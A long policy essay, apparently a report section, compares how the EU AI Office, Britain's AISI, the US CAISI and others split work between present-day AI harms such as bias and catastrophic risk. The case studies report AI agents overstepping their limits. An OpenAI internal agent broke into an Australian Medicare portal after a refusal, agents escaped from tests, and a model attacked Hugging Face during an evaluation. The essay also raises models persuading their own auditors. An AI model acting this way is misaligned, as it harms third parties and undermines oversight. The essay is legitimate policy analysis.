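The office has too few people to do everything. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the nonprofit SaferAI, told Soares that it should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. She counted only about 35 people working on enforcement, roughly the size of either the compliance unit or the safety unit. She thought the first three to six months would "set the tone for years", so the office should use its powers early instead of waiting for a major incident. She suggested cyber risks as one place to start, but warned the office not to ignore biological risks and loss of control just because nothing had yet gone visibly wrong.

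Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe worried about the opposite mistake. In *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news article published by Dagens PS in August 2026, she urged the Commission not to put all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. She argued that it should consider the whole range of risks and not let headlines decide what it enforces.

The office could follow both pieces of advice, because Touzet was choosing among companies and Lazaro Cabrera among risks. It could limit itself to five or six developers and still ask each of them about discrimination, privacy and fake nudes as well as weapons and hacking. Because so many products run on those developers' models, correcting a bias in one of those models would help more people than correcting it in one employer's software. Both women also distrusted the news as a guide to priorities. Touzet feared that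 relying on it would mean overlooking dangers that had not yet produced an incident, and Lazaro Cabrera had the same fear about harms too ordinary to report.

Touzet and Lazaro Cabrera would disagree about how the office should divide its staff's time. If it has to choose between testing whether a model can break into a network and testing how the model ranks CVs, Touzet's reasoning favours the network test, because a mistake there could be irreversible. Lazaro Cabrera could reply that biased rankings are harming people now. Neither argument establishes how many hours each test should get, and hiring more staff would only postpone the choice.

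Events since August have followed neither plan exactly. The copyright requests spread the office's attention over more than 30 companies, far from the concentration Touzet wanted. But the follow-up questions went to two frontier developers and concerned agents that had escaped from tests, much as Lazaro Cabrera had feared. In her October interview, Virkkunen said the risks were at present mainly in cybersecurity. Before the powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office was likely to begin with safety and security.

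That order of business is defensible. Agents had broken into real organisations, and the Commission was learning of some serious incidents from newspapers even though developers had a legal duty to report them. A regulator that sent questions about hiring bias first would have looked negligent. The worry is that a new incident every few months could always give the office a good reason to postpone its work on problems like hiring bias. The Commission publishes each unit's headcount, but an outsider would need to know how many hours staff spend on each kind of risk to tell whether this is happening.

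## Safety institutes that narrowed their remit, and what became of the rest

The AI Office took on more everyday work in 2026. Britain's AISI had narrowed its remit in February 2025, when ministers said it would not focus on bias, and the US institute changed course a few weeks later. Both had started with some responsibility for present-day harms as well as catastrophic risks. Neither could compel companies to act, so their history offers little evidence about enforcement, but it shows what can happen to a mission after a government drops it.

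### From "all the risks" to security

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the British institute in October 2023. According to UKAuthority, he said it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* cited the loss of human control over AI as an example of an extreme risk.

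*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), listed four priorities for testing. Three were the misuse of AI for weapons or crime, the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of control. The fourth, "societal impacts", covered biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy, manipulation, psychological effects and effects on democracy. The paper also suggested the institute might develop ways to find bias in training data.

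Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change".

Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, and that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. He added that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported projects to reduce discrimination, and its work on AI assurance, which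 means checking that AI systems are safe and work as intended.

When the government announced the change, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for the harms AISI had promised to tackle. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK. In the best-known Dutch case, the tax authority used software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

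Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, objected that security and transparency support each other. He said that if the government stopped examining the data companies use to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start" had been on security. The department went further, telling UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". That is wrong about the remit, since the department's own founding paper put biased outputs and discrimination under "Evaluation priorities", but it is closer to the truth about what the institute's staff did.

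### How much bias work AISI gave up

AISI's best-known work on bias consists of two small studies from around the time of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In the first, staff repeated earlier research on image generators, this time with newer models (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The newer models produced better pictures but still showed stereotypes. Some requests for "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

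The second study tested careers advice. Staff invented teenagers with various hobbies and school subjects, and asked a language model to recommend a career as if it were the teenager's friend. They then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs and asked again. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. With less affluent parents, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

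These were demonstrations for the summit, and the institute said it had not intended them as robust research. Still, the careers result is a problem for anyone who expects existing regulators to take over this work. The Equality Act prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race and age, but not parents' wealth, so the equality regulator could do little about a chatbot that steers poorer teenagers away from careers in diplomacy.

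By February 2024 AISI already planned to follow the bias studies with work on how people use chatbots in practice, especially how chatbots affect their psychology and beliefs. It had about two dozen researchers and could not test every model that companies released. In November 2024, three months before the renaming, AISI listed five subjects for its tests and put "the impacts on society" last.

The table compares the social subjects in the 2023 paper with AISI's work after the renaming.

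| Subject in the 2023 paper | AISI's work after February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Biased outputs and discrimination | No blog post or grant with bias in its title |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Studies of persuasion and of chatbots that tell users what they want to hear |
| Psychological effects | Research on emotional dependence on AI companions |
| Privacy | Grants to study smart wearables and software that works out where a photo was taken |
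| Effects on democracy | A study of people who ask chatbots about politics |

Bias was the only one of these subjects to disappear. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, named six kinds of risk, including "human influence" and "societal resilience", which covers the risks of using AI widely across the economy and society. The institute then set up a societal resilience team. The institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's first priorities as overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and instability in financial markets, at least two of which are present-day harms.

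Soon after AISI was renamed, Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that it was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" and no longer seemed to be focusing on AI that runs out of control. But three months later, its research agenda covered both subjects.

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists about 25 blog posts from the year before the renaming and about 70 from the 20 months after it. One of the earlier posts and four of the later ones are labelled "Human Influence", so the share stayed at roughly one in 20. None of the titles mentions bias, even when bias was officially a priority. Titles are a crude guide to how staff spend their time, but these fit Hogarth's account of the institute better than Sunak's promise.

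The grants are harder to interpret. In October 2024, under its old name, AISI invited applications for research on the risks of using AI across society. Meyer reported that the subjects it proposed included bias in transport and emergency services. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 winners in April 2025, from more than 300 applicants. Each could receive up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million. The projects dealt with health care, courts, trade unions and misinformation, among other subjects, and some may examine bias even though their titles do not mention it. Outside reviewers drew up the shortlist, but AISI chose the winners, and it has not said whether the new remit affected its choice.

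AISI was not short of money. The body that became AISI started with £100 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, says the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has about £66 million a year to spend. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* report, puts its government backing at £360 million. The totals may differ because they cover different periods. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

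So the renaming stopped little ongoing bias research. The larger loss was the bias research AISI might have done later, since companies let it examine some of their most capable models before release. No British regulator has similar access, so regulators will probably notice a biased model only after an employer or a bank has started using it.

### Where the work went in Britain

The Fairness Innovation Challenge could not replace that research. The government had launched it in October 2023, the month of Sunak's speech, with up to £400,000 for the winning projects, enough to run AISI for a little over two days. The scheme Kyle pointed to also predated the renaming by more than a year, so ministers had once thought it worth running alongside AISI's work on bias.

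The department responsible for it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was broken up in the July 2026 reorganisation that moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. According to the Cabinet Office, its Office for Equality and Opportunity, whose officials worked on discrimination, moved to the housing ministry at the same time.

AI assurance continued, but Penketh reported in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that a government-backed consortium to make AI auditing a recognised profession was launching that same week, before anyone had confirmed which department it would belong to. These auditors could eventually check many hiring tools for bias, if employers or the law required it.

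In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" and that existing regulators were best placed to do this.

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. The main one for discrimination is the Equality and Human Rights Commission, whose budget has been £17.1 million since 2012. According to Computer Weekly, that was the minimum the commission needed for its legal duties at the time, and its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, says the freeze amounts to a 35% cut. The commission has to use this budget to deal with discrimination by landlords, schools and police forces as well as by software. AISI spends nearly four times as much each year on AI alone, and in October 2026 it was promised an extra £120 million, about seven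 times the commission's annual budget.

Ministers gave the commission a growing problem to deal with but no extra money. They had begun freezing its budget 11 years before AISI was created, so the freeze was not a response to anything at AISI.

### The American institute lost the language of both missions

The US AI Safety Institute also began with a broad remit. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was meant to develop ways to test models and label AI-generated content, and to address both emerging risks and known effects of AI. It formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits. Under the consortium's original agreement, members could contribute methods for finding and correcting models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth.

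In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the members a new agreement. The list of skills expected of them no longer included "AI safety", "responsible AI", "AI fairness" or work on labelling AI-generated content. The agreement instead asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

The edit removed "AI safety" as well as fairness, which suggests that catastrophic risk had not been crowding out fairness. The new administration disliked both terms. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main order on AI in January, and Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

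Much of the US AI Safety Institute's security testing survived when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This was still work on catastrophic risk, though his examples did not include loss of control.

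CAISI continued to look for bias, but used the word in a different sense. When it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it measured how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives, as well as how easily attackers could hijack them. Such a test may help an official worried about propaganda, but it doesn't help an applicant marked down by a hiring tool because of her age.

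An executive order of 2 June 2026 turned federal AI policy further towards security. According to National Law Review, it calls for frontier developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It also provides for classified tests but expressly does not create a permit system. Classified results may help the government prepare for a new kind of cyberattack, but a bank could not use them to check whether a model treats borrowers fairly.

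The following month CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI's name later gained the words "Super Intelligence", which kept attention on the most powerful systems.

Federal agencies that already dealt with discrimination could in principle have taken over the work on AI bias. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on discrimination at work, removed its guidance on AI and hiring from its website in January 2025. In April Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. Hiring software usually discriminates in this way, because it can learn to prefer recent graduates without being told to reject older people. The commission then planned to close its remaining disparate impact complaints by the end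 of September 2025.

Federal work on consumer harm fared better, at least where children were involved. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect young people who use AI companions. But three months later it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

Some of the work on bias has passed to private lawyers. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let job applicants over 40 pursue a joint age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. Such a lawsuit can win compensation and force a company to hand over documents, but it takes years and depends on applicants who suspect that software rejected them.

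### Institutes that kept bias in their remit

Other governments did not follow Britain and the US in narrowing their institutes' remits. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to evaluating AI systems in September 2024. Its ten headings include fairness and inclusion, privacy, misinformation, security and high-risk uses. A developer that followed it would check the same model for prejudice against minorities and for help with dangerous tasks. The institute also published a guide to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Both guides describe what companies should look for, but neither identifies models that failed.

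Singapore has produced test results. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator, which works closely with the country's AI safety institute, invited people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in four language models, in English and in local languages. Tests written by Americans may miss insults about caste or about a neighbouring country's migrant workers. Singapore's institute also worked with other countries' institutes on an exercise, published in July 2025, that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. On catastrophic risk, Singapore hosted a conference in April 2025 where researchers set priorities that included keeping control of very powerful systems.

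Canada set up its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years and divided the research between two organisations. The National Research Council works on the government's own priorities, such as cybersecurity. CIFAR, a research charity, funds academics, including one group that studies bias against dialects and another that aims to protect courts from fake AI-generated evidence. Canada and the UK agreed to share information on frontier models and work on societal resilience (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

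Australia's institute is newer, and its agreement with AISI reveals little about its own priorities. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* focuses on frontier capabilities and cyberattacks, which is unsurprising because AISI's ministers helped write it.

These institutes show that a government can keep both missions in one remit, at least on paper. They are weaker evidence that a small institute can do both in depth. Canada's has less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. Guides, grants and red-teaming events cost far less than repeatedly testing every new frontier model, so an institute that does little of that testing has less reason to drop them.

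AISI's narrower focus may have helped it gain access to models. When Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive it for testing, according to The Indian Express. But AISI's money and close ties with American agencies could explain this equally well. AISI had also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, when its remit still included bias, so a broad remit had evidently not deterred those companies.

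### Competition inside the institute, or a change of government priorities?

The two explanations for why Britain's AISI narrowed its remit have different implications for governments designing an agency. If weapons and hacking tests crowded out work on bias inside AISI, a separate body for bias might have kept that work going. If ministers no longer wanted the work, they could have cut a separate body too.

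The timing gives some support to the crowding-out explanation. AISI was moving away from bias by February 2024, a year before Kyle's announcement and under a different government. It had few researchers and chose subjects where it thought it could add the most. Researchers who can test a model for biological weapons knowledge are scarce, whereas universities and charities already studied bias. AISI began with both missions, but its work on bias, which was part of one of them, declined without any order from a minister.

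But a shortage of staff does not explain why bias was the only subject to disappear. AISI later staffed studies of flattery, emotional dependence and political advice, which need much the same social scientists and experiments as the careers study did. Its budget was also growing. If other work had crowded out the bias research, all the social research should have shrunk, or at least the parts that were hardest to connect with security, and emotional dependence on a chatbot is not an obvious national security problem.

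Ministers also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which the founding paper had not listed among its priorities for testing. They had little reason to forbid something the institute was hardly doing unless they wanted to send a message. Meyer thought the change was part of an effort to align with the Trump administration. In the same week, Britain had joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration from the Paris summit. On the day of Kyle's announcement, Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of suppressing free speech in his own speech in Munich. Meyer's explanation fits the wording of the announcement better than a shortage of testers does, though the evidence is circumstantial and Kyle gave different reasons.

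Both explanations probably hold, each at a different stage. AISI's managers let the bias research lapse, and they could have revived it when staff were available. Ministers then made its end official. After February 2025, a researcher who wanted to repeat the careers study on a newer model would have had to justify to her director going against the technology secretary.

Britain had a separate unit for this kind of work, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government set up in 2018. In 2020 the centre published a long review of bias in algorithmic decisions, and AISI's founding paper listed it among the organisations whose work on societal impacts the institute would build on. Although the centre did not have to compete with a team testing AI for weapons risks, ministers closed its advisory board in 2023. In February 2024 they renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption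 Unit, a name that puts more emphasis on getting people to use AI.

Legal independence only partly protected other bodies. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has its own statute, so a minister cannot rename it or change its purpose at a conference, but ministers have held its budget at the 2012 figure. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has had its own statute since 1964. Trump dismissed two of its commissioners in his first weeks back in office and chose a new acting chair, and the commission's priorities changed without any new law.

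A separate British body would therefore have protected work on AI bias from an AISI director who preferred hacking tests, but probably not from Kyle. Parliament could have made the work harder to drop by requiring AISI to test each new frontier model for discrimination and publish the results. But AISI has no power to demand models, so a developer that disliked the tests could have stopped providing its models.

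## Cases that belong to both missions

Some cases are much harder to assign to an agency than bias, which ministers could name as a subject when they dropped it from AISI's remit. A government with two AI agencies needs to know who has the legal power to act on such a case, who has the skill, and what it would lose by giving the whole case to one of them.

### ChatGPT under two European laws

In 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, making it the first chatbot with this status. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The company must assess and reduce risks to minors, users' health, fundamental rights, elections and public security,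 among others, by January 2027, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for developers of general-purpose models.

The models behind ChatGPT also fall under the AI Act. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) both use the term "systemic risk", but the DSA applies it to risks that arise on a platform rather than to a model's capabilities, as Karathanasis explains in *The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA*.

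Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT to help plan a violent attack. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* used this example to argue for a new legal category for chatbots, before ChatGPT was designated under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). If ChatGPT searches the web for an answer, the rules for search engines clearly apply. If it answers from what the model learned in training, OpenAI could argue that they don't, though the danger is the same. Search users are only a fraction of ChatGPT's users, according to Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

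The Commission has powers under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, and the Irish media regulator helps it supervise ChatGPT under the first. The Commission's platform officials know how to check a company's account of its effects on children or elections, and the AI Office has engineers who can test the model. If the platform officials handled the case alone, they might not examine a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. If the AI Office handled it alone, the Code of Practice would let OpenAI stop examining the risk to teenagers once OpenAI had decided the risk was not systemic.

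The AI Act has a partial rule for dividing the work. Under Recital 118, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model inside a designated service is presumed to meet the Act's risk duties through the service's risk assessment, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Someone still has to decide which risks fall under that exception. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholars, the AI Act does little to clarify how the two laws relate.

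The two enforcement teams could make that decision with a shared risk matrix, a table that lists each risk once and records how each law treats it. For ChatGPT, it might begin like this:

| Risk | Digital Services Act | Code of Practice under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Help for a teenager planning an attack | Covered, as a risk to minors and public security | Only if the developer finds the risk systemic |
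| Career advice that favours men | Covered, as a risk to fundamental rights | Only if the developer finds the risk systemic |
| Mass manipulation of voters | Covered, as a risk to elections | Compulsory, as harmful manipulation |
| Help with a biological weapon | Arguably covered, as a risk to public security | Compulsory |
| Loss of control over the model | No obvious heading | Compulsory |

Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, a Berlin think tank, said that the designation sets a precedent, according to taz's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*. The newspaper also reports that duties under the Digital Services Act will probably go beyond those already in force under the AI Act. The first two rows of the table fit that expectation, but the last does not. A matrix is also easier to use inside the Commission than between independent agencies, because both teams work in the same department and their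 superiors can settle disputes over any row.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It made the server carry out its instructions, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file.

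The agent opened non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, so it may not have breached anyone's privacy. If one of those files had contained names and diagnoses, the privacy regulator would have had a strong claim to the case. But Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was still checking its logs eight days after OpenAI's first email. A rule that assigned cases by whether personal data had leaked could not have assigned this one during those days.

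Emails that the government released to parliament on 23 November show how slowly the news travelled:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day.
- On 15 September, Services Australia confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity and electronic intelligence, and took the portal offline.
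- On 19 September, the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute finally heard about it.

The institute heard so late because officials treated the breach as a cybersecurity incident. An aide to the responsible minister had to ask whether anyone had told the institute. Garrett McDonald, who runs cybersecurity at Services Australia, replied that his team had concentrated on verifying the breach and limiting the damage, and offered to contact the institute the following week. His priorities were reasonable, but repairing a server does not show why an agent ignored a refusal or whether the same model would do it elsewhere. A briefing for the minister on 18 September said the breach had no regulatory implications.

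The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then took charge of a taskforce that includes both the Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*. The directorate has the skill to reconstruct what happened on the server, and the institute is better placed to study the agent. When a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents. It plans a law on AI safety for 2027.

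A merger would not necessarily have sped this up, since the email could also have sat in a combined agency's inbox. A legal reporting deadline and a single address that forwards every report to both the cybersecurity and AI safety teams would have prevented most of the delay.

### A consumer agency asks about safety

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the probe that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official confirmed to ABC News that the legal basis is the agency's power over unfair or deceptive practices, according to *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), an ABC report carried by The Pulse of NH.

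Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The agency also plans to seek testimony from top executives and send demands to other companies later. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations when the probe became public. The subpoenas suggest it was still gathering evidence in mid-October.

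The law fits some of these incidents better than others. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to their choices. A company could have deceived its customers if it advertised that its agents stayed within set limits while knowing that they often didn't. That may be why the FTC asked for marketing material. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere do not outweigh. An agent that deleted a customer's files might meet that test.

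Either test is harder to apply when an internal model attacks another company during an evaluation, as happened to Hugging Face. No customer had bought that model or relied on a promise about it. The FTC would have to show that the attack injured consumers or was likely to, perhaps by exposing Hugging Face users' data. A model that gave a foreign army advice on weapons would have even less to do with consumer protection.

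The FTC can compel companies to answer questions, but the federal testing centre, CAISI, cannot. CAISI has people who test frontier models, while the FTC mostly has lawyers and economists. If Congress gave such cases to CAISI without new powers, the investigation would depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. If it left them entirely to the FTC, the lawyers could establish what a company had promised but would need outside help to judge whether its safeguards were any good. The FTC can also only rarely fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

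### A model that out-argues champion debaters

The three cases so far began with a product or an incident, but this one begins with a capability, persuasion. Officials have to decide who should test for it before they know how anyone will misuse it. A persuasive model could help a fraudster empty a pensioner's account or help a government manipulate millions of voters.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a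 non-political topic.

The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
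| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, they no longer outperformed the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very bad at noticing which persuaders made things up.

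In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI model raised it by 21.3 pence.

After five to ten months, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A short-lived effect could still be enough for a fraudster, who needs the victim to make only one transfer, or for a campaign in the last week before an election, which needs an opinion to last a few days. Someone trying to change a country's politics over a decade would have to keep the conversations going, and the researchers did not test whether repetition makes the effect last.

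None of this measures fraud directly. The participants were paid volunteers, the charity was real, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from giving away savings. Officials who deal with fraud would want a test with larger sums and a dishonest request, while those worried about loss of control would want to know whether a model can persuade its own auditors to drop a correct finding, a danger that Hackenburg and colleagues also mention.

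Officials working on fraud and those working on frontier risks could use the same chat platform, recruits and statistical methods, so one laboratory could run both tests. AISI, which funded the work and employs several of the researchers, already has the skill to do so. Its remit includes fraud, but it cannot order a developer to change a model. Neither can banks or the police, who see the victims. If only a fraud agency studied persuasion, it would learn about a new model's abilities from people already defrauded with it, while a frontier agency working alone might not know which methods criminals use.

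### Hiring software and pathogens

The four cases are unusual, and a comparison of two typical tasks shows why. An official who suspects a hiring tool of discrimination first compares how often it selects men and women. If the tool puts forward 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, women's success rate is 60% of men's. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The employer can then try to show that the tool measures something the job requires, such as the ability to lift heavy boxes. The rest of the case concerns the job's duties, whether a fairer test would have worked as well, and how much compensation the rejected women should receive.

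Testing whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon starts with an expert deciding which steps in making a pathogen are hard for an amateur. Testers might then give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how well they do on a harmless task that resembles one of those steps. The expert has to judge whether success on that task is good evidence of being able to do the real step, and few people can make that judgement.

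The two investigations use some of the same statistics and perhaps some of the same software for querying models, but they require mostly different expertise. Many hiring tools do not use a frontier model, so someone investigating them may never need to contact a frontier developer.

Ordinary casework also far outnumbers the mixed cases. Services Australia, the agency whose portal the OpenAI agent entered, recorded 11,413 privacy incidents in the 2024–25 financial year, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. That year, it had to notify the privacy regulator of 89 serious data breaches. Probably few of these incidents involved AI, but they give an idea of how much routine work a privacy regulator does for each report it receives of a rogue AI agent.

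### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) challenges the idea that everyday harms and catastrophes are separate. Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause civilisation to collapse. In the "decisive" version, one extremely powerful system causes a sudden disaster. In the "accumulative" version, many smaller harms wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it might once have survived destroys it.

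Kasirzadeh describes a scenario in which fake videos and targeted propaganda have made people distrust the news and their governments, AI trading systems have made markets fragile, and surveillance has silenced critics. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people disbelieve official instructions, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

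If that is right, a regulator that removes fake videos also helps prevent a catastrophe. It would strengthen the argument that a combined agency can more easily see how incidents are connected.

One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that countries now depend on one another far more, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity makes monitoring more necessary, which may be true but doesn't show that monitoring is possible. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which early warnings would show that a society was near one. The scenario also depends on an enormous cyberattack to set off the collapse, and an agency for catastrophic risk would be trying to prevent that attack anyway.

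Even if the theory is correct, it does not imply that one agency should handle everything. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for the most advanced systems and a network of separate bodies for accumulating harms, each watching its own sector and sharing what it learns. This resembles the way financial regulators look for risks building up across many firms. A health regulator would still deal with faulty medical advice and an election regulator with fake videos, but someone would have to read both sets of reports together. The Australian emails suggest that agencies will not reliably share what they learn unless the law requires it, because busy officials deal with the part of a problem they know.

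### How much of the work is shared

The shared work mostly involves the developer. It consists of getting access to a model, reading its documents, running many tests and collecting incident reports. These are the tasks for which *g*, from the earlier worked example, is most likely to be negative.

Nobody seems to have measured the overlap in staff hours. A reasonable guess from these cases is that between a quarter and a third of the work on catastrophic risk would also help people who deal with present-day harms, but only about a tenth of the work on present-day harms would help those who work on catastrophic risk. The shares differ because everyday harms involve many more companies and complaints. If 100 people worked on catastrophic risk and 300 on present-day harms, 30 people's worth of shared work would be 30% of the smaller group's work and 10% of the larger group's.

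These shares could rise quickly. If agents become a common cause of data breaches, 20 of a privacy regulator's next 89 serious cases might involve models from the same three developers. The regulator would then need the frontier testers' help every few weeks instead of once a year.
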